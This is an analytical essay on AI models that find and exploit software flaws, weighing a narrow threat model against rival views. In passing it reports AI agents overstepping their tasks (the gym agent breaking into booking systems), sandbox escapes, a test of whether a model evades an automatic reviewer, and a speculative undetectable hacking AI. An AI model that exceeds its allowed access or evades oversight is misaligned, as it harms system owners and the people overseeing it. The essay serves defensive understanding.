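# Cyber-capable AI models as finders and exploiters of flaws: the case for a narrower threat model

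## How computer break-ins work and what AI models now do in them

A cyber-capable AI model is a general-purpose AI model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems with little or no human help. Such models became a public concern on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced one, Claude Mythos Preview, in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and gave it only to selected defenders. Specialists have since disagreed about the threat these models pose. Some think they can break into anything, while others think they search quickly and patiently but get in only where someone has left a mistake, a bad setting or an exposed password.

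### The parts of a break-in

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in software that lets someone do something its makers did not intend. OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for careful security, contained one for 27 years. Anthropic reported that it let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash that machine remotely.

Intruders can also break into systems whose software has no vulnerabilities. A *misconfiguration* is a wrong or careless setting, such as one that lets anyone on the internet read a database without a password. The database software works as designed, but whoever installed it made an error. *Credentials* are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a user's identity to a system. An intruder with a stolen credential may not need a mistake in the software, because the system treats the intruder as the rightful user. *Flaw* here means any concrete weakness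 an intruder can use, whether a vulnerability, a misconfiguration or an exposed credential.

To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an *exploit*, which is a working method of taking advantage of it. The policy institute IAPS notes in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that a sophisticated exploit can take people days or weeks to make. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that demonstrating that a bug is real and reachable does not yet show that an attacker could do any harm with it. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI similarly distinguishes the skill of spotting code that might corrupt a computer's memory from the skill of corrupting the memory precisely enough to take control. An attacker who starts with neither a known vulnerability nor an exploit needs both skills.

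Vulnerabilities also differ in who knows about them. A *zero-day* is one that the makers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. A *known vulnerability* is a published one, usually with a fix that some users have not installed. Users learn from publication what to repair, but attackers also learn where to look, and repairs can be slow. IAPS explains that hospitals and public utilities often cannot take their systems offline to update them. In one survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% installed fixes at least monthly. On a machine that nobody has updated, a vulnerability with a two-year-old fix is as useful to an intruder as a zero-day.

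### An invented example: the furniture firm

Imagine a firm of thirty people that sells garden furniture. Two years ago, a contractor set up a server to test a new ordering page. The finished page went live elsewhere, the contractor left, and everyone forgot the test server. It is still running and reachable from the internet, and its software has a known vulnerability. The contractor left an administrator's password stored on it, and the firm uses the same password on the machine that holds its accounts and customer records. The office network isn't divided into separate sections, so any machine on it can connect to any other.

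An intruder finds the test server and takes it over through the known vulnerability. The intruder now has a *foothold*, a first position inside a network from which to go further. The server yields only some dummy orders and a password, but the password also opens the accounts machine. That machine is not exposed to the internet, but nothing separates it from the test server, so the intruder logs in and copies the customer records. Security specialists use the term *attack chain* for such a series of flaws, used one after another to reach a goal.

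Any one of three dull and fairly cheap repairs would have stopped this break-in. If the firm had switched off the test server, the intruder would have had no way onto the network and would never have seen the password. If the accounts machine had used a separate password, the intruder would have reached only the dummy orders, with a password that opened nothing else. If the firm had divided its network, the intruder would have had the right password but no way to reach the machine that accepted it.

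That stops only this break-in, however. A real firm has more than three flaws, and an intruder who is blocked may find a second forgotten machine or an employee who gives away a password. People in security often say that the attacker has to succeed only once while the defender has to succeed every time. The attacker can indeed choose among many chains, but the furniture firm example shows that every step in the chosen chain has to work.

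Chains can also run inside a single computer. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview linked several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The furniture firm's intruder needed nothing that sophisticated and used no zero-day. That break-in would work the same way whether the intruder was a person or a program.

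### What the model does

A language model alone only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs software, called a harness or scaffold, that passes its output to tools and feeds the results back. The model then works in a loop. It reads some code or a machine's reply, guesses where a weakness might be, runs a program to check the guess, reads the error message and tries again. In one of the tests that Cheng and colleagues describe, the harness allows 300 such turns for each attempt at a single bug. Most people would find this work tedious, but a model can do it on many targets at once.

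How well a model performs depends a good deal on its harness. According to IAPS, weaker models inside purpose-built systems have outperformed stronger models without them, and using more computing power on a task also improves results. Any claim about what a model can do therefore describes the model together with its harness and the computing power it was given.

In *Claude Project Glasswing*, its page on the programme, Anthropic describes the model's skill in security as a direct result of its general ability in coding, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find and fix the vulnerabilities in it. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an essay on the blog beren.io, doubts that a research breakthrough or sheer size explains the leap. It suspects targeted reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed.

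The two explanations are compatible, since practice at breaking software would do little for a model that could not read it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, openly combines the two approaches. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the company trains a general model further, partly to sharpen its security skills and partly so that it refuses fewer requests that could serve attackers and defenders alike. General models already have much of the skill. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports CVE Rediscovery test scores of 89.6% for the company's restricted security model of November 2026 and 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for everyday work, tested without the public version's filters for harmful requests. These scores don't show how much security practice went into training Opus 5.5. Still, if most of the skill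 comes with good coding, every company that builds a good coding model will get a fair amount of it, even if it doesn't intend to.

### From one restricted model to several

Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other developers to reach the same level before long, some of which might be careless about who used their models. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. It let its twelve founding members, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could do the same. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May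 that the company's testers had worried most about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploits and join these into complete attack chains, and less about its ability to find vulnerabilities.

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that Anthropic had other reasons to restrict the model, since it was very expensive to run and hinting at secret powers could help the company's valuation. Schneier also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already open to anyone, had performed comparably in tests. Epoch AI later traced part of the confusion over that comparison to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received was clearly better at building exploits, but Epoch AI was less sure of a leap in finding vulnerabilities, because older models were already good at it. Schneier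 accepted that the danger was real but objected that Anthropic had presented it as particular to its own model when several companies' models shared it.

Access widened over the summer, with one interruption. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as security and biology, and Claude Mythos 5 under restriction. Anthropic's system card, which reports test results, describes these successors as two configurations of one model. The US government then ordered the company to suspend all access to both. By 27 June, the government had allowed selected organisations to use Mythos again, according to Moon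 (2026) in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Fable 5 also returned.

Other companies adopted much the same arrangement, which Axios called selective access in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI released four security models in 2026. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that with the August release OpenAI split Daybreak, its programme for trusted users, into a Blue level for defensive work and a Red level for more advanced work that includes simulated attacks. Google opened Fairwind, its own limited programme for governments and trusted partners, which Flynn (2026) introduced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. A month later, Google gave trusted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the security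 filters, before other customers could use the model, according to Zorz (2026) in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*.

In December 2026 the leading models for this work are Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. They are hard to rank. Google says that Carbon beats its rivals on tests of finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but Kovacs (2026) reported that claim in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* on 29 October, before either of the other two was released. Anthropic lists Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% and GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on a test of multi-stage attacks, but notes in a footnote that each company's model faced different tasks, which makes the scores hard to compare.

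None of the three is open to the public. Security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November and is better at finding vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the vetting scheme for applicants, which has three levels of access. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers, and OpenAI told Shao that the other customers at that level would get it within weeks. Google offers Carbon to vetted defenders through Fairwind. Everyone else gets models with filters. When a user of the public Claude Fable 5.2 makes a request that looks like an attack, Anthropic's system usually passes it to an older, weaker model.

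These access restrictions limit only the models they cover. IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones and that adversaries could match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. Epoch AI reports a claim by the security start-up AISLE that even some small models that anyone can download recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw that somebody else has already found is easier than finding it first, so AISLE's result does not show that those small models match Mythos Preview. But it does suggest that defenders should expect some of this skill to be available to people whom no company has vetted.

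How the defender should respond to that depends on the *threat model*, which is the defender's account of who may attack, with what abilities, by what routes and for what purpose. The furniture firm's might be a single line about criminals who want customer records and try whatever they find exposed on the internet. Ten days after the April announcement, Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec complained in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (2026) that half the industry had forgotten how organisations actually get compromised, though Elze also called the model "legitimately impressive". By June, Anthropic was warning that attacks could become much more frequent and much less predictable. The firm's priorities depend on whether an intruder with such a model still needs a flaw, such as the forgotten server, the reused password or some undiscovered mistake in the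 code. If so, the firm should spend its money on finding those flaws before the intruder does. If the intruder can get in without one, switching off the test server will do very little to protect the firm.

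## The narrow view: a model gets in only where there is a flaw

People who hold the *narrow view* think that an intruder with a cyber-capable model still needs a concrete flaw to get in, and that defenders should therefore focus on those flaws.

*Stop saying AI hacked the system* (2026), by the technology journalist Anthony Caruana, states this view most bluntly. It followed several news stories about AI agents doing things their creators did not expect, such as getting into a gym's systems to move someone up the queue for a morning class. Caruana thought the stories left out the owners of those systems. The AI "found an unlocked side window and climbed in," Caruana wrote. The weaknesses were there before the agents arrived, and human intruders have used such weaknesses for decades.

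Two university researchers had made similar arguments in the spring, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mohammad Ahmad, who teaches information systems at West Virginia University, wrote in *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat, but it doesn't rewrite the rules* (2026) that the vulnerabilities the model found were "not new in nature". Many were variations on well-understood mistakes, and the model found them by following the standard steps of security testing, only much faster. Ning Zhang, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, said in a WashU article that the danger comes from tireless searching at machine speed, not from any ability to out-think people. Zhang added that an attacker who has found a weak spot still needs access, time, skill and sometimes luck to exploit it.

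Justin Elze, the TrustedSec specialist who complained about the industry's short memory, gave the example of "exploit kits", ready-made software that attacked people's web browsers. Years ago, criminals with little skill could rent these kits cheaply, and that seemed unprecedented too. Then the industry dropped the browser plugins that the kits relied on, and Windows became harder to exploit. This example is probably the best argument for the narrow view, because cheap, automated attacks declined when the flaws they depended on went away.

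The most prominent holder of this view is Richard Horne, chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. In April, he told Sky News that new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities" (Manthorpe, 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*). By November he was more worried and saw a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for far too long.

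None of these people thinks the models are harmless. Elze calls it denial to treat Mythos Preview as one more overhyped demonstration. Caruana points out that attacks are now cheap enough to justify targeting a victim worth a few hundred dollars. The furniture firm in the earlier example might once have been too small to bother with, but by Caruana's reasoning it no longer is.

The case for the narrow view usually runs together four claims, any of which could be true without the others:

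1. Every break-in passes through some concrete flaw.
2. The flaws that intruders use are mostly of familiar kinds.
3. The models are strong at finding and exploiting flaws, and weaker at staying hidden, keeping their access and judging what matters.
4. Defenders should therefore spend their money on removing flaws.

### Every break-in passes through a flaw

The claim that a model gets in only where there is a flaw is nearly true by definition. "Flaw" here means any weakness an intruder could use, so it is hard to describe a break-in that would refute the claim. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, although the institute had planted no flaw in it. This result fits the claim, because if the models got through, they used some weakness, though an unintended one.

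The claim that a model gets in only where there is a flaw fits every possible break-in, so we can't use it to predict how many to expect. Someone who thinks AI models can get into almost anything can accept it and add that almost everything has a flaw. The disagreement is about how many systems have a flaw that an attacker can reach, and how much it costs to find.

The claim still has some practical use. It implies that after a break-in, investigators have a flaw to look for and repair. It also implies that a system with no reachable flaw would be safe from any model, however capable, though perhaps no one runs such a system.

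Caruana also concludes that a system's owner is responsible for its vulnerabilities. This seems right for the furniture firm but wrong for someone who ran OpenBSD in 2025, before anyone had found the old vulnerability in it. Caruana describes such old vulnerabilities as a failure of red teaming, the practice of paying people to attack one's own systems. But few owners could have paid for a search of that quality, and the software's maker was better placed to do it. So the existence of a flaw doesn't settle who should have found it. Martin mentions in the same report that the British government plans to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches that their insecure products cause.

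### Is a person who can be fooled a flaw?

Suppose the furniture firm had switched off its test server. An intruder posing as the old contractor writes to the bookkeeper and asks for the administrator's password, and the bookkeeper sends it. The intruder gets in even though the software works as its makers intended and every setting is sensible.

Such cases are too common to set aside. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attacks on public-facing applications, misuse of valid accounts, attacks on remote services, or phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages. The NCSC judged in 2025 that attackers were almost certainly using AI to help with this kind of deception.

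Holders of the narrow view could count the bookkeeper as a flaw. Caruana comes close to this by treating deception as one more weakness in an attack chain. But anyone can be fooled, so every organisation with staff would then have a flaw it could never remove. The first claim would have even less content, and the advice to remove flaws would be impossible to follow.

They could also say that the flaw was the password, which became an exposed credential when the bookkeeper sent it, and not the bookkeeper. This fits the definitions well enough, but it concedes that the intruder *created* the flaw, since a thorough check of the firm's machines the day before would have found nothing wrong.

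A better answer is to look at the process around the person. The glossary of NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system or a process, which is broader than the usual software meaning. The firm's process let one person, after one message, hand over a password that opened everything. The firm can require a second proof of identity at login, or a call to a number it already has before anyone shares a password, and it can make sure that no single password opens the accounts machine. The bookkeeper would still be as easy to fool, but the mistake would do much less harm. If deceived staff count as a flaw in this sense, the first claim still has some content, but "removing flaws" has to include limiting the damage that one error can do.

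The same reasoning applies to some AI systems that companies have installed themselves. The NCSC warned that attackers would exploit them through prompt injection, in which text that the system reads contains instructions it should not follow. An assistant that follows an instruction hidden in an email has much in common with the bookkeeper, and it is similarly sensible to assume that somebody will fool it and to restrict what it can reach.

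### Are the flaws familiar?

Whether intruders mostly use familiar flaws is an empirical question, and the answer could change. It also depends on the meaning of "familiar", which people who make this claim use in at least three senses.

Ahmad means the *type of mistake*. Programmers have made the same sorts of errors for decades, and a new example of an old error isn't a new kind of threat. The OpenBSD vulnerability could be entirely familiar in this sense, but it was also a zero-day. Nobody knew about that particular flaw, so hearing that it was of a well-known type tells a defender very little.

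Others who hold this view mean a *particular vulnerability* that somebody has already published and usually fixed. In June 2026 Horne gave the NCSC's assessment that by 2028 attackers would probably use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. This sense is much more useful to defenders, because they can usually install a fix.

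Elze mostly means the ways attackers get in: stolen passwords, phishing, exposed equipment at the edge of the network, and old, unpatched vulnerabilities. Elze recommends The DFIR Report, which reconstructs real break-ins from the evidence investigators collected, and thinks anyone who reads enough of it will see the same few routes repeatedly.

The NCSC's 88% figure is about routes as well, and it is weaker evidence for the narrow view than it looks. An intruder who uses a zero-day against a public website and one who uses a two-year-old vulnerability both count as attacking a public-facing application. The figure also covers the year to the end of August 2026, and the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks only from September, so the 88% probably describes mostly human intruders. Finally, investigators can classify only the break-ins they can explain, so the figure may leave out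 some of the unfamiliar ones.

There is less evidence about the models themselves, but some of it supports the narrow view rather well. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, and that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Caruana had described the incidents in the news as involving "previously undiscovered" vulnerabilities. If these tests are typical, Caruana made the AI sound more inventive than the argument required.

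None of this establishes a limit on what the models can do. Attackers use familiar flaws because they work and take little effort to exploit. Elze remarks that attackers need only one workable path and that most networks offer several. If defenders closed those paths, attackers would have a reason to put more effort into finding better ones. Elze recounts that as software makers closed off older routes, attackers turned to scripts, document macros and other ordinary features that companies could not switch off because their staff needed them. Those features were not mistakes, and few people would have listed them as flaws before attackers began to abuse them.

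### How the NCSC's 2025 forecast held up

In May 2025, eleven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the NCSC judged it highly likely that, up to 2027, AI would increase the volume and impact of break-ins by improving existing techniques, "rather than creating novel threat vectors". It expected the most significant development to be AI help in finding and exploiting flaws in code or configuration. The time between a vulnerability's publication and the first attacks on it had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten it further. It also warned that technical surprise was likely.

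The NCSC held much the same view a year and a half later. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the annual review it published on 3 November 2026, it judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, adds that the NCSC thought attackers were more likely to use AI to enhance and scale existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. Three weeks later the agency wrote that none of the weaknesses used in the AI-assisted attacks it had seen was new, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

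The 2025 forecast about techniques had held up well, but it covered new ways of attacking, and a new vulnerability is a much smaller thing. AI had found new vulnerabilities by November 2026, and Anthropic had counted thousands in the spring. In the week before the annual review, according to ABC News, governments and companies were rushing to fix two critical ones that AI had helped to find in a programming language behind 70% of the world's websites. The NCSC's November judgement would already have been wrong as a description of what AI can find, so it is plausible only as a prediction about what attackers will choose to use.

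The NCSC's tone changed on 1 December, when Peter Haigh wrote for the agency in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of the leading models altered the risk calculation for all organisations. The simulated network with no planted flaw prompted the article. The advice remained familiar, however, and KBY Technologies summarises it as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours.

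Haigh's post is consistent with the 2025 prediction about techniques, since a model can become far more capable while using the old ones. It is harder to reconcile with another judgement from 2025, that advanced attacks were unlikely to be automated from start to finish by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. That judgement now looks like the part of the forecast most likely to fail, though a simulated network differs from a defended company and 2027 has not begun.

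### Strong at getting in, weaker afterwards

Once inside, an intruder who wants to stay for months has to avoid notice, keep a way back in when the defender resets passwords or replaces machines, and work out which few of many thousands of files are worth having. On the narrow view, models are weaker at this work. Zhang told WashU that even with tools that find weak spots, "You still rely on human expertise to connect the dots." Elze likewise denies that models have removed the need for human tradecraft, and observes that in real cases the sophistication usually appears after the first entry, not before. If so, the models' most celebrated skill, finding and exploiting flaws, helps most with getting in, which never took ordinary intruders much skill.

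Models might be uneven in this way because success is easier to measure in some parts of an attack than in others. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has argued that attackers' work suits automation because it has a clear measure of success, since an exploit either works or doesn't. Martin reports that Chismon was comparing attack with defence, but the point also applies to the different parts of an attack. A model can see at once whether an exploit worked and try again, but when it tries to stay hidden, it may get no feedback until the defender cuts off its access, which is too late to learn much. Files aren't labelled with their value either, so a model also lacks a clear measure of success when judging which ones matter.

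This reason depends on how people have trained and used the models so far, which could change. A developer could train a model on networks with alarms and count each alarm it set off as a failure. In 2025 the NCSC thought it highly likely that by 2027 skilled attackers would be using AI to help them avoid detection. The AI-assisted attacks it observed in autumn 2026 were noisy and easy to detect, but according to Martin, the agency warned that this might not last if the makers of future tools prioritised stealth.

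Zhang's distinction between finding a flaw and exploiting it was fair for older models, but it is already weaker. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, its testers worried most about the model's skill with exploits. Zhang's other obstacles have weakened less. An attacker outside the network still has to gain access, and existing defences can still make a real vulnerability hard to use.

The claim also draws too sharp a line between getting in and what comes afterwards. At the furniture firm, the step from the test server to the accounts machine depended on two further flaws. A model that is good at finding flaws will be good at this part of the work too. Elze likewise expects faster exploitation to shorten the path to deeper control once an attacker has gained a foothold by the usual means.

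Even if models remain bad at hiding, that might not protect many victims. A spy needs to stay unnoticed for months, but a thief who copies customer records in ten minutes can succeed even if the theft is discovered the next morning. This weakness is therefore more reassuring for a foreign ministry than for a retailer.

### Should defenders spend on removing flaws?

The recommendation follows from the other claims only if defenders can remove flaws faster than attackers find them. A firm that repaired one flaw a week while attackers found ten might do better to assume that somebody will get in, and spend the money on alarms and backups.

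People who hold the narrow view have reasons for optimism. Zhang argues that AI can repair vulnerabilities at scale, just as it can find them, and that defenders have direct access to their own code and systems, while attackers must usually work from outside and spend effort on every barrier they meet. The NCSC also believes that defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own the systems and can change them, though Martin quotes its warning that the advantage is "not a given". Horne's hope for the longer term depends on suppliers using AI to find vulnerabilities in their own products, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

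Chismon is more pessimistic, at least for now. An attack that goes wrong usually just fails, but a repair that goes wrong can take down the live system it was meant to protect. Chismon notes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that stops the company's computers and a botched repair that does the same. So a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, which slows the defender but not the attacker. This is a serious objection to Zhang's symmetry, because although AI may write the fix as quickly as it finds the vulnerability, a person still has to decide whether installing it is worth the risk.

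Elze argues for a less demanding requirement. Most vulnerabilities never matter, because attackers can't reach them, can't do anything useful with them, or have easier options. The catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, contains only a small fraction of those published. "Infinite bugs were never the issue," Elze writes. On this view, defenders only have to stay ahead of the discovery of flaws that lie on a path an attacker could take and would find worth the effort. The furniture firm can leave many mistakes in its office software unfixed if it switches off the test server. But, as Elze admits, AI also helps attackers pick out the useful flaws sooner, and a flaw that took too much effort to exploit last year may take little this year.

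Elze does not think faster repair will be enough in the long run, and gives the example of American retailers. For years thieves broke into the networks of large chains, including Target and Home Depot, and copied card details from the memory of the payment machines. Better detection did not end this, but chip cards made stolen details harder to use in shops, and encryption increasingly left intruders with nothing usable on the payment machines. The retailers' networks still had flaws, but exploiting them no longer made much money. The furniture firm could similarly delete the customer records it no longer needs, so that no intruder could copy them, whichever flaw let the intruder in.

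## Two rival views: general hacking power, and old flaws at a new scale

Critics of the narrow view fall into two camps. Some think that a model good enough at finding flaws has *general hacking power*, meaning that it can get into nearly any system, so an attacker's need for a flaw protects hardly anyone. Others, who hold the *scale view*, accept that intruders mostly use familiar flaws but think that cheap, fast searching turns these old flaws into a new threat.

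### The argument for general hacking power

Few people in security would dispute that large systems contain flaws, since even OpenBSD had a serious one for decades. An intruder who could find such flaws reliably could break into any large system, even one with a careful owner, and most systems worth breaking into are large.

People who hold this view add that the ability is general, because it comes from reasoning, coding and persistence. A burglar who has mastered one make of lock may be helpless with another, but a model that can read code and keep trying for days can turn from a browser to a hospital database. They can also point to models that broke into things in the course of other work. The AI agent in the gym story, for instance, was trying to get somebody into a morning class. (The more famous break-in at the AI company Hugging Face is a poorer example, because OpenAI's models were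 taking a hacking test at the time.)

OpenAI now tests for this behaviour in ordinary office work. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an evaluation in which an automatic reviewer blocks one of the model's actions. The testers watch whether the model stops, looks for a safer way, tries much the same thing again, or exploits a poor configuration to get around the reviewer. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. This is reassuring about how the model behaves when nobody asks it to attack anything, but it is weak evidence about what the model could do for someone who did ask.

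The weak step in the argument is from "general" to "nearly any". A skill can be general because it applies to every kind of system, or because it succeeds against nearly every system. A family doctor treats every organ but doesn't cure every disease. The evidence about coding and persistence supports the first kind of generality. To succeed against nearly every system, a model would also have to find flaws it can reach in every barrier between the internet and the goal, and do so at a price somebody will pay.

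Suppose, for illustration, that a target has three barriers and a model has a 50% chance of finding a usable flaw in each. It gets through all three 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If its chance at each barrier rises to 90%, it gets through all three about 73% of the time. An improvement that looks moderate on a test of single flaws could therefore make a full breach almost six times as likely.

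Persistence could have a similar effect. Ten independent attempts, each with a one-in-eight chance, would succeed at least once about 74% of the time (1 − 0.875¹⁰). But attempts on the same system are rarely independent, because whatever stopped one attempt is usually still there for the next. So the case for general hacking power depends on the model having a high chance of passing each barrier, even in well-built systems, or on it continuing to find really different approaches.

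### From "Hacker-AI" to a leaked draft

*Hacker-AI and Digital Ghosts*, a forum post about a future hacking program, presents an early and extreme version of the idea. The program it describes can find, use or create vulnerabilities in any device it analyses, steal keys and passwords without leaving traces, hide from every method of detection, and make itself impossible to remove. According to the post, such a program could spread around the world within minutes and leave governments powerless, and the first country to have one might stop anybody else from deploying another. The post also acknowledges that there was no evidence that anyone had built it.

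Even this argument depends on flaws. The post begins with ten weaknesses of ordinary computing, such as software that attackers can alter unnoticed and secret keys that sit unprotected in memory, and the author then observes that for an attacker "a single unknown vulnerability suffices". The author comes closest to dismissing flaws when asking who cares about perfect software if attackers can plant a backdoor and erase the traces. But to alter a perfect program, an attacker must first reach a machine that holds it, and that takes a flaw somewhere else.

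One commenter thought the post greatly overrated hiding, because the world has so many kinds of device and so many detection systems, and the program would have to fool them all. The author replied that there were at most about ten thousand such systems and that the program could make them give false reports. Tests of current models give the commenter some support. Irregular, a security testing firm, compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on short individual tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%, while success at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%.

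By spring 2026, Anthropic was using similar language about a real model, Claude Mythos. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a draft blog post announcing the model that the company had accidentally left open to the public. Anthropic wrote that the model was far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities and that it expected a wave of models that could "exploit vulnerabilities in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

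That sounds like general hacking power, but the draft describes a race between people who exploit vulnerabilities and people who fix them. Someone who holds the narrow view could accept that whole description and still disagree about who will win. Anthropic also planned to give defenders early access so that they could strengthen their code, which would be pointless if stronger code made no difference.

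The leak came from a misconfiguration. The software behind Anthropic's blog made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting, and Nolan reports that this exposed close to 3,000 unpublished files. Two security researchers found the material independently. Supporters of the narrow view can cite this as a reminder that secrets still leak through careless settings. Their opponents can reply that if Anthropic left such a gap while preparing to warn the world about security, nearly every organisation will have gaps too.

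### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI gives the idea its most exact form in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous ability. Under this policy, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention;
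- devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when a person gives it only a high-level goal.

A *hardened* system has extra protections, added by its makers or owners, so that a single mistake seldom lets an attacker take control. The definition covers "many" such systems, not "nearly all", and gives no number. Flaws are also part of the definition, since a zero-day is a vulnerability.

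GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI said the model could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. On 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model the company rated Critical.

One was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated, because the model may have learned about old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the vulnerability the testers had given it, so it recalled a different published one and exploited that one instead.

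OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public only after the model's training data ended. Astra took full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have memorized. OpenAI's experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, it found unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into working attack chains. The browser chain ran commands on the underlying computer once the browser opened a certain file, and the operating system chain gave an ordinary user account complete control of the machine.

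GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models meet the Critical threshold and relays the company's view that they are the most capable models it has released for cybersecurity tasks. A model that improves on one already rated Critical could hardly get a lower rating, so the case for GPT-6.2 Astra rests largely on the September evidence. Two weeks after the system card, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) added further support by reporting that both Astra models, with safeguards off, solved the simulated network that had no planted flaw.

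Irregular was more restrained about GPT-6 Astra. The firm thought attackers with access to it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, because the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities. But Irregular found that these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

This seems to contradict OpenAI's rating, but the two may differ mostly in what they count as a target. OpenAI's experts tested the model against hardened products. The browser chain needed somebody to open a file, and the operating system chain started from an account on the machine. An organisation that uses those products can add its own barriers, such as a segmented network and staff who watch for intruders. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's condition about exploits by defeating products and still be unable to get into most well-run organisations. The Critical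 rating is good evidence that a model can find flaws even in carefully engineered products, but weaker evidence that it can get into nearly anything.

### "Almost any computer on Earth"

The best-documented retreat from the stronger claim is Rob Wiblin's. He hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and writes about risks from AI. In April 2026, a few days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he described it in an explainer video as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he wished he hadn't said it.

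He also explained his reasoning for the line, so it is easy to see where it went wrong. Mythos Preview could apparently find major zero-days in every important browser and operating system that Anthropic had tried, which seemed comparable to the ability of the best state hacking groups. Those groups can get into any normal person's or company's devices if they make the effort, so he reasoned that the model could probably do the same with enough time, computing power and some help from Anthropic's staff.

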